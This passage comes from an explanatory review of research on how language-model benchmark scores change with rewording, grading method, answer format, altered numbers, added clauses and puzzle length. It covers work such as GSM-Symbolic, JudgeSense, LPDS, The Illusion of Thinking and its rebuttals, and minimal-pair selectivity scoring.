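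For *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih and colleagues added MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and a test of calling software tools. They ran each test on 18 to 21 models and counted the questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings but not in others. For the median model, these made up 55% of TruthfulQA, 37% of MMLU and between 20% and 24% of GSM8K, MATH-500 and the tools test. They made up only 6% of SimpleQA, where the models failed most questions in every wording.

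Failing a question in its original wording often didn't mean a model would fail it in other wordings. When the median model failed a GSM8K question in its original wording, it got at least one other wording right 64% of the time and most of the wordings right 28% of the time. When it got the original right, it failed at least one other wording 18% of the time.

### Wording or chance

Faghih and colleagues ran an experiment that separated the effect of wording from chance. The comparison reported earlier, of Qwen3 8B's answers to one wording and to two, was part of this experiment. Four models answered about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

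Two replies differed in correctness more often when the question was reworded than when the wording stayed the same, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got about 1% of questions right, so rewording could turn very few correct answers into wrong ones. Asking a question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in one wording, raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1 to 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of five correct answers by up to 11 points. An evaluator who repeats a single wording will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable a model is for people who word questions in their own way.

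Hardware variation also affects the estimates. When the researchers ran the same GSM8K wordings through four models a second time at temperature 0, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed. This changed the estimated accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of questions, usually because the result for a single wording was different. A small difference in accessibility on one question is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

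### When two models swap places

Faghih and colleagues also compared 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility differed by no more than two points. In 62 pairs (53%), one model did better on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. This is not very surprising, because when two models have nearly equal means, the one that scores higher on one measure is bound to score lower on the other at k = 2, and often will at k = 5. A more useful figure is 11, the number of pairs in which the gaps on both measures were larger than two points.

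The choice of measure matters a great deal in those few pairs. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same mean accessibility on MMLU, but Llama 3 scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. On the tools test, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 9.6 points higher than the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5.

Changes to a single model can have the same effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models answered 78.3% of GSM8K questions correctly in every wording, up from 70.5%. On MMLU, reasoning lowered their average accuracy by only 3.0 points, but the share of questions they got right in every wording fell from 51.6% to 40.6%.

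A test can measure mean accessibility without collecting extra replies by asking two wordings of half the questions instead of one wording of every question. Faghih and colleagues found that this method estimated mean accessibility about as precisely as it did ordinary accuracy on every benchmark except MATH-500, which had only 106 usable questions.

### Which rewordings do the most damage

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) sorted rewordings by type to see which types lowered accuracy the most. One language model produced the rewordings, a second checked that the correct answer had not changed, and a third graded the replies. Eight freely downloadable models answered 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of hard competition problems, at temperature 0. On average, about 20 rewordings per problem passed the check.

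The researchers report three scores for each model. The first is its accuracy on the original wordings. In the worst-case score, a problem counts as solved only if the model gets the original and every rewording right. In the best-case score, it counts if the model gets any version right. On GSM8K, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the originals, 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

The damage varied widely by type of rewording. These are the shares of correct answers that some of them turned into wrong ones, pooled over all the models and benchmarks:

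| Change to the problem | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Splitting it into a series of smaller questions | 48.9% |
| Writing it like a computer program, with named variables | 41.2% |
| Telling it as a story | 27.9% |
| Replacing words with symbols | 25.3% |
| Changing only the spacing | 11.7% |

The worst types were largely the same across models, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.77. The program-like version also corrected more wrong answers than any other type, 21.6% of them. Answers that a model had given with high confidence, measured by token probabilities, held up better than others, but rewording still made 18.5% of them wrong.

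The spacing result gives a rough baseline. Extra spaces should barely change the meaning, so part of the 11.7% probably comes from grading errors and from problems the model first got right by luck. Some of the losses in the other rows will have the same causes.

Phi-4's worst case is far lower than the results of Faghih and colleagues suggest. In their study, the median model had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K as Phi-4, 93.8%, but answered 77.8% of the questions correctly in every wording. One reason for the difference is that Thakur and colleagues used more wordings, and a worst-case score can fall but not rise as wordings are added. Thakur and colleagues also used stranger rewordings, which recast problems for a chef or a detective and in program form.

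The rewordings may also have been less faithful. Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings or the grading. In their example of a problem split into smaller questions, the original problem includes the fact that the third of four books on a shelf is 5 mm thinner than the second. The reworded version replaces this fact with the question of how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information. Unless the 5 mm appears elsewhere in the new version, that reply was correct, and missing facts may partly explain why this type of rewording was the most damaging.

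When the researchers used other models to write, check and grade, the average share of problems on which a model lost a correct answer fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. The models' ranking by fragility hardly changed, so the comparison between models is more dependable than the size of the effect. Qwen3 8B is an exception, because it scored 48.0% on the original GSM8K questions here but 93.2% in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Different samples of questions can't explain a gap that large. A problem in the set-up, such as a limit that cut its replies short, seems more likely.

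On GSM8K, 41% of Phi-4's correct answers stayed correct in every rewording, compared with 6% for Mistral 7B, which had scored 48.4% on the original questions. By this measure the stronger model was much more robust. Thakur and colleagues conclude instead that the scores of the best models depend most on wording, because strong models lose far more answers than they gain. The share of answers that stayed correct is a fairer measure, since a model that starts at 93% can gain only seven points but can lose 93.

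All eight models had between 7 and 34 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The study therefore can't show how the largest models respond to the same rewordings.

### Does rigid grading create the effect?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers grade answers. Suppose a program marks a reply as correct only if it contains "£8". A model might answer one wording of the pens question with "£8" and another with "eight pounds". The program would mark the second reply wrong, although the model had solved the problem both times.

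A common way to score multiple-choice tests is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the options and take the most probable one as its answer, without reading a written reply. Changing the labels from "A" to "(1)" can shift those probabilities even if the model would have written out the right answer in either case.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and layout around each question. They graded the answers with rigid methods and then with a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates was 28 points with rigid grading and half a point with the model grader. The rankings of four open models were also much more consistent across templates with the model grader, with an average correlation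 of 0.92, compared with 0.30 under rigid grading.

A program that recognises equivalent expressions can also avoid the problem. When Hua and colleagues used one to grade competition maths, the rankings were as stable as those from the language model grader.

Studies with flexible graders still find that models are sensitive to rewording, so rigid grading can't be the whole explanation. Thakur and colleagues used a model grader that accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. Faghih and colleagues treated equal numbers alike in their maths tests and still saw individual results change.

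The human checks in Hua and colleagues' own study support the same conclusion. People marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, but a user who asked one of the remaining questions could have got a right or a wrong answer depending on the template.

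The two sides mostly measure different things. Hua and colleagues show that rigid grading can produce large swings in average scores and rankings, and earlier studies that relied on it probably exaggerated the problem. Individual answers still change under flexible grading, though. Hua and colleagues also did not change the questions themselves, so their results don't show how models respond to reworded questions.

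### Graders react to wording too

A language model used as a grader may change its judgments when its instructions are reworded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this effect in 25 models on 880 items. Each model judged an item under two equivalent instructions, such as one asking whether a statement was "factually correct" and another asking whether it was "accurate". It also judged the item again under identical instructions, so that the researchers could subtract changes that occurred without rewording.

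Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rated the coherence of summaries from one to five. It gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the instructions were identical and 79.2% of the time when they were reworded, a loss of about 21 points. The average losses for the four tasks were:

| What the grader had to decide | Loss of agreement after rewording |
|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from one to five | 18.1 points |
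| Whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Which of two replies is better | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues had decided that a loss below two points would not matter in practice. Several of the graders came from the same developers and may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, they could be confident that the loss exceeded two points only for coherence and truth. The coherence figure is high partly because a five-point scale leaves room for small shifts. When they reduced the scale to "high" and "low", the coherence loss fell to 7.4 points.

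These figures probably overstate the problem for questions with known answers. Hua and colleagues gave the grader a correct answer to compare with, but none of these four tasks included one. Matching "eight pounds" to "£8" is easier than deciding from memory whether a statement is true. The study also didn't test any OpenAI models as graders, though they are often used for grading.

An evaluator can avoid part of the effect by giving the grader the same instructions for every wording, but the style of the replies can still affect the verdict. If a model answers one wording with a single word and another with a paragraph, a lenient grader might accept a vague paragraph where it would have rejected a vague word. People can check for this by grading by hand a sample of the replies whose verdict changed between wordings.

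### Changing the form of the answer

Evaluators can also keep the subject of a question and change its answer format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They wrote three wordings in each format and counted a format as solved if a model got at least two of the three right. Three language models graded the replies that needed judgement and decided by majority vote. People agreed with the automatic grades 95% of the time.

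GLM4-9B answered only 12.1% of the questions correctly in all four formats. After training on questions in every format, it reached 19.6%. Training on multiple-choice questions alone raised its multiple-choice scores but did little for the other formats. Converting only about 30% of the training questions gave most of the benefit.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the difference between question formats. A person may recognise a name in a list without being able to recall it, or may know that one option is false without knowing which is true. Someone who passes the multiple-choice version and fails the open one may therefore not have been confused by the wording. People who checked a sample of Liu and colleagues' conversions judged that the answer had stayed the same in only 92% of cases, so some of the failures will come from faulty questions.

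### The strongest models

The models that changed their answers most in these studies were usually small. Larger ones have done much better, though researchers have mostly tested them on reworded instructions rather than reworded questions.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past papers of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The models received each question with three different prompts: a plain request for the answer, instructions to act as an expert tutor and work through the options, and an order to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% on the three prompts, in that order, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. None of the eight models' overall scores differed significantly between prompts.

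With scores this high, few answers can have changed between right and wrong. GPT-5 got 1.2% of the questions wrong with the plain request and 1.4% wrong with the tutor's instructions, so at most 2.6% of its answers can have changed in this way.

For the two smallest models in the study, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Ku could not show that the three sets of instructions gave scores within two points of one another. In another experiment, Ku shuffled the answer options. GPT-5's result changed on five of the 1,037 questions, while DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B's changed on 308, although its accuracy only rose from 56.7% to 57.5%. Much of the change in the smaller model's results was due to chance rather than the new order, since it gave the same answer five times in a row on only 35% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

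Medical images are a harder test because the evidence is less clear-cut. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models chest X-rays along with the patients' reports and asked whether each X-ray was normal. They put the request in four equivalent forms, including a plain question and a checklist. They measured agreement between the four with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

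In one experiment, the researchers added old, unrelated reports, such as one on a knee scan. Agreement was nearly perfect for GPT-5 (0.947) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.964), but only 0.240 for the small open model Janus-Pro. In another experiment, they removed the image or the report, or replaced one of them with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. Agreement was 0.753 for GPT-5, 0.762 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.046 for Janus-Pro.

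Restrepo and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly, because the requests were not worded identically in both. Still, the lower figures make sense, because when an X-ray and the report conflict, a model may rate "normal" and "abnormal" about equally likely, and a slight rewording can then change the answer. GPT-5 also ran at its default temperature, so some of the disagreements between its answers may have come from random sampling.

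Consistent answers could also be wrong. When the report contradicted the X-ray, GPT-5 usually followed the report, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 18%.

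## Changing the numbers or the length of a problem

Changing the numbers in a problem can catch a model that has memorised the answer, which rewording can't do. It is also easy, since a program can write thousands of variants from a template and work out the answer to each.

### How a template works

A symbolic template is a question with slots in place of its names and numbers, along with rules for filling the slots and a formula for the answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made 100 templates from the school maths problems in GSM8K. One of them, which Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *LPDS*, goes roughly like this:

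"[Name] peels [a] [food] a minute, then fries them in batches of [b], which take [t] minutes each. How long does she need for [n]?"

| Slot | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Name | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and others |
| Food | Shrimps, onions, clams and others |
| a, the number peeled per minute | 4 to 15 |
| b, the size of a batch | 20 to 50, in steps of five |
| t, the minutes per batch | 5 to 20 |
| n, the total | 60 to 200, in steps of ten |

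The answer is n/a + (n/b) × t, where n is the number of onions, a is the number peeled per minute, b is the number fried per batch and t is the minutes each batch takes. If Claire peels 8 onions a minute and fries batches of 40 for 12 minutes each, 120 onions take 15 minutes to peel and 36 to fry, or 51 minutes in all. With a = 7, b = 35, t = 9 and n = 140, the answer is 56 minutes.

The template also requires a and b to divide n exactly. Without this constraint, the program could choose 120 onions and batches of 50. The formula would then count 2.4 batches, while a cook would need three. The same problem came up with 13 pens in packs of three.

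If a model does worse on new variants than on the original questions, it may have seen the originals in training and memorised their answers. The gap could also arise because the new numbers are larger, which makes arithmetic mistakes more likely, because the template contains an error, or because there were few original questions and the model did well on them by chance. A model that does equally well on both sets may still have memorised the steps of the solution, which it can apply to new numbers.

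### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each template, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, mostly small ones that anyone can download, along with four from OpenAI.

GSM-Symbolic also makes some problems longer by adding clauses. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. An added clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the answer becomes $24. A second takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings the answer down to $18. Another version of the test adds a clause that should not affect the answer.

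These are the accuracies of four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

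Most models lost a few points when the names and numbers changed, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models of the time could not reason logically and were instead imitating solutions from their training data.

The results for added clauses are weak evidence for this. A problem with two more clauses has more steps, so people would presumably get it wrong more often too, though the researchers did not test any people. O1-preview, the strongest model, did about as well on the longer problems as on the originals.

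### How much of the drop was chance

The comparison uses only 100 original questions. A model with a true accuracy of 85% could easily score from 78% to 92% on a set that small. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, tested whether chance could explain the gap between the original questions and the variants. They found that it could for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better.

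Two of those four results may come from a mistake in the published figures, where someone seems to have copied numbers from one row to another. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version both have a score of 25.6% on the variants, with identical standard deviations, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. Llama 3 8B and its tuned version both have 74.6% on the variants, after scoring 61% and 74% on the originals.

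However, a gap that chance could explain may still be real. Ivanova and colleagues also picked one model from each of seven families and analyzed the seven together. With the largest model from each family, the tendency to do worse on the variants was just significant (p = 0.047, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time). With the smallest, it was not quite significant (p = 0.078).

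The two groups also disagreed about the spread of scores. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the 50 sets, and Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this as a sign of fragile reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues replied that some spread is normal. By their formula, a model with an 82% chance of solving every question would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. In a revision of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that someone who understands a school maths problem should solve it every time, so a true reasoner's scores should hardly vary.

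Both sides are partly right. A model that always solved some templates and never solved others, like Model A in the earlier examples, would get the same score on all 50 sets. Phi-3.5-mini was much closer to Model B, which has the same chance of success on every question. Its scores therefore varied no more than chance would produce, but that variation shows that the model often solved one variant of a problem and failed another.

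Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. Their method takes into account that some templates are harder than others and that 50 variants of one template are not independent questions. They found a significant change for eight of the 20 models, before correcting for the number of tests.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range. After allowing for the size of the numbers, Długosz and colleagues no longer found a significant change for four of the eight models.

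The effect of larger numbers depends on the model. In one published template, the original question has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues used separate addition tests to estimate that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points, close to its overall drop of 5.9. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimated reduction was only 0.8 points.

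Arithmetic errors explain less of the drop for Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its working and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by only about two points.

To separate arithmetic from the rest of the problem, Długosz and colleagues also had the eight models write short programs and let a computer do the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop was then no longer significant, which suggests that arithmetic had caused it. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B had a significant drop only with the original prompt format. The researchers could explain this only by patterns learned in training, though they acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to the format is another possibility. None of the 20 models had more than 30 billion parameters, and none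 was recent.

### Clauses that should not matter

The largest drops in accuracy came from adding irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on these questions than on the originals.

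*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. The models' accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. One rejected clause gave an item's price from the month before, €12, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use. On the approved questions, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

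The drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, one of the models in the original study, so this doesn't show that newer models have overcome the weakness. The choice of questions made the difference. Many of the added clauses were ambiguous, and a careful person might also have used them in the calculation.

The filtering may have been too strict, though, because a clause that misleads language models may also mislead the model that checks it into rejecting a fair question as ambiguous. Opus 4.6 also checked the clauses and approved three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. But both checkers were language models, and nobody gave the questions to people.

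Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every mistake in the original study either. One question gave the current prices of some school supplies, asked what Liam should pay now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

### Searching for the hardest variants

A random sample of variants can miss the ones that a model gets wrong. Mondorf and colleagues developed logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS) to look for them. It fills the slots of a template with the values most likely to make a particular model fail.

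The search needs a score that shows whether it is getting closer to a failure. To calculate one, the researchers collect 200 of the model's correct responses to variants of the same template. For each response, they average the model's activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They then measure how far the average for a new response lies from the others, using the Mahalanobis distance:

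D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the average for the new response, μ is the mean of the averages for the correct responses, and Σ describes how much those averages vary in each direction. If each average were a single number instead of a long list, D would be the squared number of standard deviations between h and μ. A response 6 units from the mean would then score 9 if the correct responses had a standard deviation of 2, and 1 if they had a standard deviation of 6.

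Mondorf and colleagues call this score "difficulty", but it measures how unusual one model's working is, not how likely a group of people or models is to fail. It still helps predict failure. When they compared wrong and right responses by Llama 3.1 8B to the GSM-Symbolic templates, the wrong one had the higher score 80% of the time. A simpler score based on the text alone did almost as well, at 78%. It counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the response into the nearest correct one.

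The search works as follows:

1. Start with one version of the question and change one slot at a time, keeping to the template's constraints. Add a few random variants to widen the search.
2. Use a quick score, calculated from the question alone, to choose promising variants, and include some others at random.
3. Run the model on these variants and calculate the full score for each response.
4. Keep the 16 variants with the highest scores and repeat, for 15 rounds in total.

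Mondorf and colleagues tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy was 9.7% lower on random variants of GSM8K questions than on the originals, and 17.6% lower on the variants the search explored. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 2.2% and 9.0%. The largest difference they report is a drop five times as big on the search's variants as on random ones. Llama 3.1 70B held up best, with a drop of only 2.3% on the search's variants, but it got only 42% right on the 5% of variants with the highest scores.

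If the template is sound, each failure shows that the model does not reliably solve that type of problem. The search can't show how often ordinary users would see such failures, because users don't choose numbers to make a model fail. Suppose a model fails 500 of a template's 100,000 variants. The chance of a wrong answer on a random variant is 0.5%, but a search could return 16 variants that the model always gets wrong. A random sample gives a better estimate for ordinary use if the template's numbers are similar to those in users' own questions.

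The search may also lead to harder arithmetic. Mondorf and colleagues read some of the responses and found that those with mid-range scores typically contained small arithmetic mistakes, while those with the highest scores often had more serious errors.

Developers can use these failures as training material. The researchers collected variants that Llama 3.1 8B had answered incorrectly, divided them into thirds by score and trained a copy of the model on each third. Accuracy on templates outside the training set rose from 69% to 83% after training on the highest-scoring third, but only to 73% after training on the lowest.

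### How small errors add up

Researchers can lengthen a puzzle gradually while keeping its rules the same. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the nine back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks.

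If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing m moves without a mistake is p^m. At 99.9% accuracy per move, its chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, is 0.999^1,023, or about 36%. The calculation is the same as for pass^k, with moves instead of attempts.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
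|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would nearly always solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks and nearly always fail with twelve, even though its accuracy per move is the same in both. To solve the ten-disk puzzle nine times out of ten, a model could make only about one mistake in every 9,700 moves.

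### Puzzles that grow until models fail

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles of adjustable size to test reasoning models.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 when n = 3 |
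| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without long reasoning. They also measured the accuracy of other reasoning models, including o3-mini. A program checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero for both. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer reasoning, but near the size where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they were well under their output limit. Models given the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping still failed at about the same size.

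Errors compounding at a constant rate don't explain the sudden collapse. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but then their success rate fell to zero. A model that solved six disks 90% of the time would still solve eight about 65% of the time if its accuracy per move stayed the same. The models must therefore have become less accurate per move as the puzzle grew, or stopped before finishing.

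The number of moves was also a poor guide to which puzzle was harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models saw few of them in training.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

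In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiment. A full solution takes about ten tokens per move, or about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Claude and DeepSeek were limited to 64,000 tokens, so neither could write out a full solution for 13 disks.

But most models failed before nine disks, far below that limit. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models cut their answers short before they run out of room. The evidence is a model's reply, posted on social media, that stopped partway and included a note that this was to avoid a long answer.

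Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request, so no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They began to fail at four disks and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. Answer length therefore can't fully explain the failures, at least for this model.

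Lawsen also asked four models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, although there were too few trials for a precise estimate. The models could therefore produce a correct method for a puzzle size at which accuracy had fallen to zero. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they may have remembered the program. Writing a program also doesn't test whether a model can carry out the moves itself, which the models in the original study failed to do.

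The strongest objection concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every answer as a failure, so those results are not evidence of what the models can or can't do. The failure with three pairs is still evidence, because that puzzle has a solution.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes about 200 moves. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three. The larger puzzle is easier because repeating a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. With a boat that holds three, pairs have to split up, and few sequences of moves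 are safe.

### When single steps are hard

If small random mistakes are the main problem, dividing a task into single steps and checking each one should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that a system called MAKER completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system generates each move separately and chooses it by majority-style voting among several answers.

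Voting helps a lot when mistakes are independent. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least three out of five are wrong is about one in 100 million. A model that took the majority of five answers at every step would then complete all 1,048,575 moves about 99% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this approach fails on Checker Jumping. They gave models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. By contrast, on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step.

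A single hard step can make voting fail. Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour takes 195 moves. Suppose a model always gets 194 of them right but chooses the same wrong move 60% of the time on the remaining one. Its average accuracy per move is 99.7%. If errors were spread evenly, it would have a 55% chance of completing the puzzle, but its true chance is 40%. With enough votes, that chance falls to almost zero because the wrong move almost always wins.

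Pushkin and Abbé therefore had the models look ahead. When the votes on a move disagree, their method asks for the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then votes again on the disputed move. A bad move may lead to a contradiction later in the sequence, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour in 76% of runs, while voting on single moves succeeded in only 16% of runs even with 12. GPT-5.2, set to use little reasoning, succeeded in every run with 16 and in 80% of runs with 17, a puzzle that takes 323 moves.

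The hard steps were mostly different for each model, so they can't simply be the hardest positions in the puzzle. To predict how a model will do on a long task, an evaluator therefore needs to know both its average accuracy on single steps and whether its mistakes are spread out or concentrated on a few steps.

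## Changing one fact that should change the answer

A program that always prints "£8" would pass any consistency test. Minimal pairs detect such a program by changing a fact the answer depends on.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 shows why testing a model on one version of a question isn't enough. Should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? Most models answered "walk", but the person has to drive because the car needs to be there. A model that answers "drive" may have accounted for this, or it may just tend to choose driving. A second version, in which the person is going only to buy a gift card, helps distinguish the two. The person can now walk, so a model that still answers "drive" probably didn't account for why the car was needed in the first version.

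### Scoring the two versions together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, score such questions in pairs. In one version an unstated constraint applies, such as the need to bring the car. In the other, an edit removes it. They write p_A for the chance that a model chooses the constrained action (here, driving) when the constraint is present, and p_R for the chance that it chooses the same action when the constraint is gone. Selectivity, S, is the difference between them:

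S = p_A − p_R

Balanced accuracy is the model's average accuracy on the two versions, which works out as (1 + S)/2. These are the scores of some imaginary models:

| Model | p_A | p_R | S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "drive" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always says "walk" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Says "drive" only when the car is needed | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Usually notices the constraint but drives too often | 95% | 30% | 0.65 | 82.5% |

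The usual test includes only the version with the constraint, so it measures p_A. The model that always answers "drive" gets a perfect score on this test, although its selectivity is zero.

A model can miss a constraint that applies (at a rate of 1 − p_A) or apply one that doesn't (at a rate of p_R). The usual test overstates balanced accuracy by half the difference between these two error rates. For the last model in the table, the rates are 30% and 5%, so the test overstates balanced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

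Selectivity is closely related to the stricter practice of giving credit for a pair only when both answers are right. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, S is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong.

### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues first measured how much the distance and the need for the car each affected the answers of seven freely downloadable models. They took the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the model's immediate answer and calculated log p(walk) − log p(drive), which is positive when "walk" is more probable. They did this for a car wash and a coffee shop, each at the same 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres.

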